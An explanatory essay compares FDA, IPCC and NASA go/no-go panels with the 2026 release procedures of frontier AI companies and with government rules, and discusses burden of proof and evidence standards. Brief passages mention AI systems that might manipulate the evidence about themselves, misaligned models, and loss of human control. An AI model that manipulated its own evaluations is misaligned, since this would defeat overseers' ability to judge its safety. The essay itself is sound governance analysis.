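# How expert panels should make go or no-go decisions on releasing frontier AI models

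## What a go or no-go panel does, and three that have long records

In a go or no-go decision, someone decides at a set point, on the evidence then available, whether to proceed with a release or launch. Drug regulators make these decisions about new medicines, and space agencies make them about rockets. AI companies face the same choice with every frontier model, meaning a model among the most capable of its time. They decide whether to deploy the model, which means putting it to use either inside the company (internal deployment) or with customers and the public (external deployment).

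The evidence on whether to release a frontier model usually spans more fields than one person knows well. It may include both microbiology and computer security, for example. This is why a panel, a group of experts, is used to advise on the decision or make it. The decision-maker is whoever has the final say, and the rules may bind the decision-maker to the panel's answer or leave room to overrule it. For most frontier models in late 2026, the decision-maker is the company itself, following its own procedures. Panels with long records exist only in other fields, and three serve as precedents here: the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the author teams of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the flight readiness reviews of the US space agency, NASA.

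### Two errors, one of them nearly invisible

A panel can err by releasing something it should have held back (a wrong go) or by holding back something it should have released (a wrong no-go). Unless the evidence improves, reducing one error tends to increase the other. The balance depends on the standard of evidence, which is how strong the case must be before the panel may say go. It also depends on the burden of proof, which determines whether the decision is go or no-go when the evidence is inconclusive.

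In July 2026, an FDA committee of outside experts voted against deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy for the heart disease that accompanies Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The experts decided that Capricor had not proved the treatment's benefits, Fidler (2026) reported in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. That is a weaker finding than that the treatment does not work, but it was enough for a vote against because Capricor had the burden of proof.

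If deramiocel does work and the FDA follows the vote, patients will go without it, and nobody will see how they would have fared with it. A bad release leaves injured people and a date on which things went wrong, but a refusal leaves no comparable evidence of whether it was wise or foolish.

A later success doesn't settle whether an earlier no-go decision was right. Replimune, another drug company, won a committee's support for its melanoma drug the same week, after two earlier rejections and despite what Gardner (2026), in *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*, called persistent concerns among FDA scientists. Even if the drug proves excellent, the rejections may have been right on the evidence available at the time. The same applies to rocket launches. In February 2026 NASA moved its Artemis II Moon rocket back from the launch pad because of a helium problem, which engineers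 traced to a bad seal, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Now Targeting April 1 for Artemis II's Launch Around The Moon* (2026). They replaced the seal, and the crew flew around the far side of the Moon on 6 April (NASA, 2026). The flight used the new seal, so it didn't show whether the old one would have failed.

So an organisation that grades its panel by known mistakes will count wrong gos and miss wrong no-gos, which pushes the panel towards caution. The people who pay for a delay feel its cost every time, whether or not the delay was justified, and they push the other way. (Some wrong gos hide too. A reckless release that happens to end well looks like good judgement.)

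### Three kinds of panel and three precedents

Panels also differ in what a vote commits anyone to. An advisory panel gives its view and someone else decides. Its members can be candid because they do not answer for the outcome, but the decision-maker can ignore them or never ask. A deciding panel settles the matter itself, so the result depends heavily on its decision rule, which is how members' votes are combined, such as by majority, supermajority, unanimity or single veto. In a certifying panel, each member vouches for one part of the whole, such as the engines or the crew's health. This makes a named person responsible for every part, but it may leave no one in particular responsible for how the parts fit together. Real bodies mix these types. None of the three precedents gives a committee of independent experts a binding yes-or-no vote.

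The FDA, which must approve a medicine before a company can sell it in the United States, keeps about 30 advisory committees. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), an audit by the congressional watchdog, describes the two that review opioid painkillers. Each has 11 core voting members under its charter, including one consumer representative, and may also have a non-voting industry representative. The FDA can add temporary members with special knowledge, and it invited an average of about 29 people to each of 17 opioid meetings between 2018 and 2025. The committees meet in public and often vote on whether the FDA should approve a drug, or on a narrower question about its risks and benefits. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends simultaneous voting, in which members vote at the same moment without seeing other votes, over sequential voting, in which they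 vote aloud one after another. Someone then reads each member's name and vote into the public record. The FDA makes the final decision after receiving the committee's vote and discussion.

The FDA sometimes goes against its advisory committees' advice. McKenzie's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* (2026) reports a count by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the agency did so in three of seven decisions in 2025, compared with 16% of decisions between 2020 and 2024. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend. It is much clearer that the agency now consults its committees less often. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, 55% of the drugs the FDA approved in 2010 had gone to a committee, compared with 6% in 2021. BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'* (2026)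 reports that the committees had not met since July 2025 and were due to meet on 30 April to discuss two cancer drugs.

The IPCC, founded in 1988, is a panel of governments, and its experts work in author teams. Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations nominate candidates, and elected officers choose among them, aiming for a spread of scientific views and regions and a mix of newcomers and experienced authors. The authors assess what researchers know about climate change, its effects and the possible responses, and must stay neutral on policy. They must identify rival views that have significant scientific support, and they must use calibrated language, which is a fixed set of terms for degrees of confidence or probability, each with a stated meaning. They produce a long report and a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments accept the long report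 as a whole but approve the summary line by line, with the authors present to make sure that every change still fits the underlying chapters, as the IPCC (2024) explains. The governing principles, reproduced by the US environmental agency, the EPA (2016), require all sides to try for consensus and, if they fail, to explain differing views and record them on request.

Scientists control the chapters of an IPCC report, but governments must approve the summary. Whether their approval distorts the science is disputed. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the approval sessions, cites John Houghton, a former member of the IPCC's leadership, who maintained that no change to a summary was ever political, and social scientists who increasingly doubt it. A companion chapter, *Procedures* (2022), warns that written procedures do not describe what people actually do. That warning applies equally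 to the FDA and NASA.

NASA's flight readiness review is the last major assessment before a launch. Its board consists of senior managers, most of them from inside the agency. NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) covers flights that carry astronauts to the International Space Station on privately built spacecraft. For these flights, the board includes the agency's chief engineer, its chief medical and safety officers, the directors of three NASA centres, the programme managers and a manager from the company that supplies the craft. The company and the programme present the evidence, the work still open and the risks they want NASA to accept. The chair, who heads NASA's space operations, then polls the board. Each member answers for the area they manage, but NASA also expects them to comment on other areas. The chair weighs the poll and decides.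 The members sign a certificate of flight readiness, which counts as endorsed only once everyone has signed.

This arrangement joins a certifying panel to a single decision-maker, and they can disagree. A formal, signed refusal to agree with a decision is called a non-concurrence. NASA's plan has a similar mechanism, the formal dissent, which anyone in the programme may raise and the chair may override after recording it. Having such a right does not mean people will use it freely. NASA's *STS-121* (2006) summarises a briefing in which Wayne Hale, who managed the space shuttle programme, praised everyone's willingness to speak up at the reviews before a 2006 flight and called it a huge step forward. A panel can also vote "go" before all the work is finished. NASA's *Artemis II Flight Readiness Polls Go to Proceed Toward April Launch* (2026) reports that the Artemis II board polled "go" on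 12 March 2026 for a launch on 1 April, with some work still to finish.

| | FDA advisory committee | IPCC | NASA flight readiness review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits | Outside experts, a consumer representative, sometimes industry without a vote | Expert authors, then governments | Senior managers, each with an area |
| Question | Do the benefits of this product justify its risks? | What do researchers know, and how surely? | Is every part ready, and does NASA accept the remaining risk? |
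| Result | Named votes and a public discussion | A report and an agreed summary | A poll and a signed certificate |
| Who decides | The FDA | Authors on the chapters, governments on the summary | The chair |

### How a frontier model differs

Some of what these bodies have learned is about how people behave in groups, such as whether members copy one another's votes or whether a junior engineer speaks up. These lessons plausibly carry over to a panel on AI, though this is an inference from other fields. Thresholds and track records carry over far less well because they depend on what is being reviewed.

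Drug companies run controlled trials, which compare patients who receive the drug with similar patients who do not. An AI company can test what a model can do and how it behaves under examination, but before release it cannot compare a society that has the model with one that lacks it. A drug's side effects also fall mainly on the patient, who may benefit from the drug, whereas misuse of an AI model can harm people who have never used one. Opioids are the closest pharmaceutical case because the pills reach people without a prescription, and GAO lists drug abuse and risk management among the subjects that members of one opioid committee should know.

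A drug committee can also ask how a new product compares with the treatments patients already have. An AI panel can similarly distinguish a model's absolute risk, which is all the risk it poses, from its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other available models already pose. A panel could reach opposite decisions about the same model depending on which of the two it considers.

The IPCC does not decide whether to launch anything, so it can correct an error in a summary without a machine having run in the meantime because of that error. The IPCC also works slowly by design. It schedules three rounds of review, normally of at least eight weeks each, or about 24 weeks in total, not counting the time for writing. A company with a finished model is unlikely to wait that long. The newer equivalent body for biodiversity allows a fast-track assessment, and *Procedures* credits it with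 a responsiveness that the IPCC lacks. AI panels can borrow climate science's way of describing disputed evidence, but it offers no example of acting on such evidence against a deadline.

NASA's review is in some respects the closest match to an AI release decision, but the two differ in three ways. Physics helps to set a rocket's launch date. Artemis II had seven possible days in April 2026 because the Earth and the Moon must line up. An AI company has no such physical limit and could move its date by a month, so the pressure to keep it comes from customers and competitors. A rocket also has known parts, each with an owner who can sign for it. Teams at an AI company can sign for their security measures or for a set of tests, but no one can sign for the part of a trained network that holds its knowledge of viruses, because engineers did not build it as a separate part. Finally, the Artemis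 II astronauts, whose lives were at stake, took part in their own readiness review by video link, while most of the people a frontier model might harm have no place in the review of its release.

Knowing the risks of a system's parts is not enough to know the risk of the whole. NASA's inspector general had cited a threshold of 1 in 30 for the loss of a crew on Artemis missions, but when reporters asked how Artemis II compared, officials would not give a figure. They explained that estimates existed for components and subsystems, but the complete rocket had flown only once, SpacePolicyOnline reported. Every new frontier model has a similarly short record on the day of its release, and it has no component estimates.

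A flight also ends, and when NASA makes an exception to its readiness criteria, the exception normally covers only that mission. A model stays in use, and people keep finding new things to do with it by connecting it to other software, training it further or having many copies work together. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict access or switch it off, but if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. This makes it harder to rely on a safety case, which may be the most natural document for an AI panel to vote on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, so a "go" based on one covers only the uses and form of access described in it.

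## How frontier release decisions are made in 2026

At every leading AI company, executives rather than a panel of independent experts decide whether to release a model. The companies differ in whom the executives must consult first and in whether anyone outside management can block a release. Most of the written procedures began as voluntary promises, which a company can rewrite, but some new laws require companies to follow whatever they have published.

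### Anthropic

Anthropic's written procedure for the Claude models is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and is still the newest version on the policy page, which Anthropic (2026) updated on 2 December.

Decisions under the policy centre on a Risk Report. In this report, the company identifies the catastrophes it worries about, presents evidence on what each model can do and tends to do, describes its safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. The company must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and an FDA committee faces a similar question.

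Anthropic's own experts carry out the assessment and draft the report. The company then asks other staff to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and it usually consults trusted outsiders too. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to ensure that the company carries out its Responsible Scaling Policy. They judge whether the assessment is adequate and decide what to deploy or develop as a result. After deciding, they send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board.

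So at Anthropic some people give criticism and others decide, but no panel votes. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two officers. The company may use staff criticism to improve the report, but nobody has to answer it. Sending the criticism to the board and the Trust is still a real safeguard, because directors who received only the finished report would have trouble telling whether the experts agreed or half of them opposed the decision. But the directors receive the criticism only after the officers have decided.

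The one exception is when AI systems like Anthropic's pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors and explain how that comparison affected the assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If this marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

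It makes sense to require more signatures when a company argues that its rivals would do the same thing anyway, since every company in a race can make that argument. But the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a "major role". The two officers lose their sole authority if it does, and they also approve the text that describes it. The best protection against a description that suits them is probably that at least 200 employees receive the unredacted report.

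The procedure is also tied to reports rather than releases. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, each covering its models as of a single date, and it can release new models between reports. If a new release is significantly more capable than the models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly, the company must publish a separate analysis. If a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic has 30 days after recognising them to publish its analysis, so employees may already be using the model when the analysis appears. The next Risk Report must discuss whether such internal decisions still seem reasonable.

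NASA, by contrast, issues a separate certificate of flight readiness before each flight. The closest equivalent for a single Claude release is the Responsible Scaling Officer's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions, and the policy doesn't specify any steps for that approval. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does have a section on the review that precedes internal deployment. It also argues in eight numbered claims that the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, is low enough to manage. The report then includes Claude's own review of the assessment. That review may catch errors, but it cannot count as an independent opinion on whether Claude is safe, and Anthropic itself expects in its policy that future AI systems might manipulate the evidence about them.

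GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Version 3.0 dropped this unconditional promise in February 2026. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace the company's whole research and engineering staff or that has helped to double the pace of AI progress. It must delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It must also delay if all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. In other cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

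Anthropic's reason is that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. That could well be true, but no rule would stop a release even if the experts found the model unacceptably risky and persuaded everyone at the company.

Executives can stop without a rule requiring them to. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a 14-day wait before the company uses new frontier models to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Press accounts differ on what else Anthropic was holding back. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails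 in new essay* (2026) reported a delay in training. Version 3.4 does not include the 14-day wait, so the people who introduced it can end it until it becomes a formal rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called the company's voluntary actions first steps that it hopes to formalise over time.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has a standing panel, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs before deployment. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can approve or reject the recommendation. They can also decide without the group, so it cannot block a release by withholding its advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

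The Safety Advisory Group is an advisory panel like an FDA committee, but without the public votes. Its members advise colleagues and superiors in private, so if leadership rejects their advice, outsiders may never learn of the disagreement.

In May 2026 the company added a second document to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, gives the fuller account of how evidence turns into a decision:

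1. Before deployment, staff run tests that can be repeated cheaply on many models. The results indicate whether a model may have reached a new risk tier in areas such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control.
2. Staff weigh further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, and judge whether it has in fact reached the tier.
3. They assess the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If it is above an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further safeguards.
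4. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI writes down why, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold.

Recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts inform the written justification "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI can consult outside experts but does not have to.

The requirement to write down what would undermine the justification is a good one, and other companies could easily copy it. It forces the people who approve a release to state which of their assumptions matter. OpenAI's main compliance framework is much vaguer about who those people are. Under it, a model within acceptable risk "may be approved", but the details of deployment governance are in an appendix of the Preparedness Framework. The compliance framework therefore describes the assessment and leaves the decision rule to the Preparedness Framework, which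 is voluntary. In the European Union, a separate company, OpenAI Ireland Limited, provides the models, and its directors add a further layer by overseeing systemic risk.

The Safety and Security Committee is potentially a stronger check than anything in Anthropic's ordinary procedure. It is a committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation's board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano, who worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government, will join. When Delaware's attorney general cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025, the terms gave the committee, which sits outside management, authority to halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. How effective this veto is depends on whether the committee learns of the Safety Advisory Group's doubts before the launch, and neither framework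 guarantees the committee a vote on each release.

Any panel also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) cites an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help with biological or cyber attacks, and moved its work into other groups. Those groups may do the work just as well, but the reorganisation changed who supplies the evidence while the published procedure stayed the same. The framework of May 2026 still lists a Head of Preparedness among those who can propose amendments.

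### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind comes closest to voting on a safety case. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, and a corporate governance body must find it adequate before general release. The same review applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. The governance body is a sort of deciding panel, but its members come from inside the company and the framework gives no decision rule.

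Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 leaves the decision to senior leaders, after a review by research and product teams. Meta stops developing a model if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome that Meta has identified and Meta cannot reduce that risk. It does not release a model that would make such an outcome significantly easier without fully enabling it. The word "uniquely" makes a marginal-risk test part of Meta's ordinary standard, whereas Anthropic treats a marginal-risk argument as a reason to involve the board.

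xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, relies more on numbers. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 makes deployment depend on results such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and on being dishonest less than half the time in a test of honesty. It assigns owners to particular risks. A numerical limit is harder to talk one's way around than a holistic judgement, but somebody still has to choose the number, and a model that lies 49% of the time would pass this one.

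| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Votes and dissent | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts, other staff, usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | No vote; staff criticism goes to the board and Trust | Redacted Risk Reports every three to six months; a system card (a report on tests and safeguards) with new models |
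| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, outside experts if asked | Chief executive or a delegate; a board committee can halt a release | No vote described; a written justification for accepting the risk | Both frameworks; system cards or other reports at launch |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | None described | Framework; reports on new models |
| Meta | Research and product teams, other reviewers as needed | Senior leaders | None described | Framework |
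| xAI | Owners of particular risks | No deciding body named | None described | Framework; reports on new models |

The fourth column is the emptiest because none of the five companies publishes how many people were for and against a release, or commits to publishing signed objections. Some may keep such records privately.

### How outsiders score these procedures

The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria include whether the company has a defined protocol for go or no-go decisions, an owner for each key risk and a management committee dedicated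 to risk.

The overall scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from not doing things that at least one competitor already did. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or named a capability level at which it would pause development. If a company hasn't decided in advance how much risk is too much, its experts have to debate both the limit and the evidence at the same meeting, when the model is already finished.

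The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, gives AI companies letter grades based on a broader set of indicators, including information sharing and current harms. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

Both assessments predate Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's second framework, so they are a poor guide to the current texts. They also depend heavily on what companies choose to write down. A company with a vague framework but a stubborn safety team could make better decisions than its score would lead readers to expect, while another could ignore its excellent framework. The expectation that practices from aviation or nuclear power will reduce harm from AI rests on an analogy, though a sensible one. Nobody has shown that higher-scoring companies release fewer models that they should have held back.

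### Who outside the company could block a release

Frontier models have no equivalent of FDA approval. A company may release one unless someone stops it, and very few people have the power to do that.

The main federal instrument is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. Developers can then give the government early access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the review lasts up to 30 days and that the government gains no authority to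 approve or block a launch. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* adds that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licences, preclearance or permits, so the legal basis for federal testing under the order is the developer's consent.

It is unclear whether developers feel free to refuse. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary in form but notes how much institutional machinery it creates. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) goes further and calls it a de facto licensing system. It adds that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House finalised the framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White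 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The government has also shown it is willing to restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Secret voluntary testing gives the NSA a chance to find dangers that a company would miss, because the NSA knows things about cyberattacks that it cannot share. But a company can ignore a private warning and release its model without breaking any rule, and if it comes under private pressure to hold back a safe model, it has no published standard to appeal to. Outsiders would have trouble detecting either error.

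In late September the White House followed up with an accord on what it calls super intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI firms accepted voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. For now, the accord adds reviewers inside the companies but doesn't change who makes the final release decision.

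State laws are binding, but they mainly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A company can now be fined for skipping a step in its own release procedure, but it still chooses the steps and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 does not give California the power to refuse a release.

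New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, says these developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would also have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties closer to California's. Courts will therefore mostly have to decide whether a developer's paperwork was accurate and on time, rather than whether a release was reasonable, which the ban could have required.

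Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Under SB 315, these audits will be annual from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can discover that a company ignored its own procedure, but because companies release several models a year, they will usually discover this after the models are in use.

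The European Union has the strongest powers of these governments. Companies sign its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they go ahead, and to give regulators a report on the model. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act applies whether or not a company signs. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model, demand safeguards if it finds a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. Providers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. However, the Commission does not approve models in advance, and it cannot recall copies of published weights.

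Proposals in Congress differ considerably. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced system without complying with it. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would let officials block a model only if they showed a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has said it will revise that wording. Amodei's November essay outlines a broader law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embed evaluators in the companies, and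 limit how fast AI can improve itself.

Under the leaked draft, most cases would probably be decided by whether the harm was "imminent." Before release, the harm from a model usually depends on what thousands of people will later do with it, so a government lawyer would struggle to show that any particular catastrophe was imminent. A court could therefore agree that a model was dangerous and still have to allow its release.

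## What must be shown, and by whom

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, officials would have to prove that a model was dangerous before they could block it. US drug law instead requires a company to prove that its drug is safe and effective before selling it. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin. A panel asked whether the company has shown that its model is safe will then answer no, which holds the model back, but a panel asked whether anyone has shown that the model is dangerous will also answer no, which releases it. Members who agree on every fact can therefore give opposite advice, depending on which question they are asked.

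### How the question settles thin cases

The FDA works under both rules. The maker of a new medicine must show that it is safe before selling it, but since 1994 companies have been free to sell dietary supplements without approval, and the FDA has the burden of proof if it wants to remove one. In 1997 the agency proposed limits on ephedra, a herbal stimulant in weight-loss pills, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths. It didn't ban ephedra supplements until 2004. A new medicine with the same record would probably have stayed off the market for those seven years while its maker tried to explain the reports. The burden of proof also shifted before the Challenger launch in 1986, when managers in effect asked engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

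Anthropic has already faced this problem with a frontier model. In May 2025 it added stronger protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, and after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the company's policy. Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone" and expects to be in it for a long time. If he is right, many of the hardest release decisions will depend on who bears the burden of proof.

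Who should bear the burden of proof depends on how much damage each error would do. Suppose a panel thinks a model has probability q of being unacceptably dangerous, and that a wrong go would do 99 times as much damage as a wrong no-go. The expected damage is 99q from releasing the model and 1 − q from holding it back, so release is better only if q is below 1%. If the two errors were equally damaging, the cut-off would be 50%. Nobody can measure this ratio for a frontier model, but if the panel members never discuss it, each will use their own.

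### The FDA's standard

Since 1962, Congress has required drug makers to provide "substantial evidence" that a medicine works. This means adequate and well-controlled studies, including clinical trials, from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. The FDA has traditionally asked for two such trials, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Because the law specifies the kind of evidence required, a company cannot substitute encouraging anecdotes for a missing trial, however many it has.

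The law is less specific about how to show safety than about how to show effectiveness, but it is just as clear about the burden of proof. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show that it is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe. Trials miss rare harms, so "safe" cannot mean free of risk. If a side effect occurs in 1 patient in 1,000, there is about a 5% chance that nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients will have it (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The agency therefore has to weigh a drug's benefits against both its known risks and those the trials could not detect.

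When the FDA consults a committee, it can divide this judgement into separate questions, asking whether the company has shown that the drug works, whether it has shown that the drug is acceptably safe, and whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Sometimes the agency combines the last two, as it did in June 2024 for a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder that paired the drug MDMA with therapy. Members voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show that the treatment was effective, and 10 to 1 that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. So at least one member accepted that it worked but still thought it too risky, which a single vote on approval would have hidden.

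An AI panel could divide its judgement similarly, by asking what the model can do, whether the safeguards will hold, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. These questions require different knowledge. A microbiologist may be the best judge of what the model can do but have no special insight into whether its benefits justify the risk. The panel cannot rely on the controlled trials at the centre of the FDA's standard, so it needs another way to decide how much evidence is enough.

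### Four standards for a frontier model

Companies and researchers have proposed four main candidates.

| Standard | What goes in | What a panel can check | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold not reached | A level of ability set in advance, and test results | Whether the tests were hard enough and the results fell well short of the level | Tests miss an ability, or the danger comes from something other than ability |
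| Safety case | A claim, an argument for it and evidence for each step | Whether the terms are clear, the steps follow and the evidence supports them | The writers overlook a hazard, so the argument never deals with it |
| "Strong argument" | Whatever reasoning and evidence the company thinks persuasive | Whether the members are persuaded too | "Strong" has no fixed meaning, and the company may judge its own argument |
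| Numerical risk limit | Estimates of how likely and how severe each harm is | Where the estimates came from and whether they fall below the limit | The estimates are mostly guesswork, which a precise figure conceals |

Capability thresholds are the most common standard in practice. Google DeepMind, for example, plans "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The alert is meant to trigger if a model might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. A threshold gives a panel something definite to examine. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that capability is only a proxy for risk. The same model may be more or less dangerous depending on who is trying to misuse it and what it is connected to.

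Tests can also underestimate a model's ability, and developers can improve a model after testing it. The EU's code of practice therefore calls for a safety margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave it out. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a sixfold buffer with more general requirements, explaining in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the science of testing was not mature enough to say how large the buffer should be. That is an honest reason for not naming a number, but a panel still has to decide how large a margin to require.

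A panel cannot check some thresholds by testing the model. One way for a model to reach Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is to help double the pace of AI progress. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 the company clarified that it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI dramatically sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. A panel applying this threshold would have to measure progress across the field and then judge how much of it AI had caused.

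The consequences of crossing a threshold can also distort the measurement. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher levels would have forced the company to pause or slow down. Karnofsky recalls "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He was arguing for the change of policy, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults. Still, his account is unusually frank for an insider's, and it is a good reason to have people who aren't responsible for the launch date decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

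A numerical risk limit avoids the proxy by defining how much harm is too much. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

Checking the aviation figure through flying alone would take about three billion flight-hours without a failure, by the same arithmetic as in the drug trial. Engineers instead estimate it from the failure rates of parts and the backups for each part, which they cannot do for a trained network. The misuse of a model also depends on people who adapt to its safeguards, so even millions of clean test runs might be weak evidence of safety against a determined attacker. xAI's numerical limits are easier to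 check because they apply to behaviour in tests, but they don't measure how much harm the public might suffer. For now, a numerical limit is more useful for making experts explain their estimates than for settling the decision.

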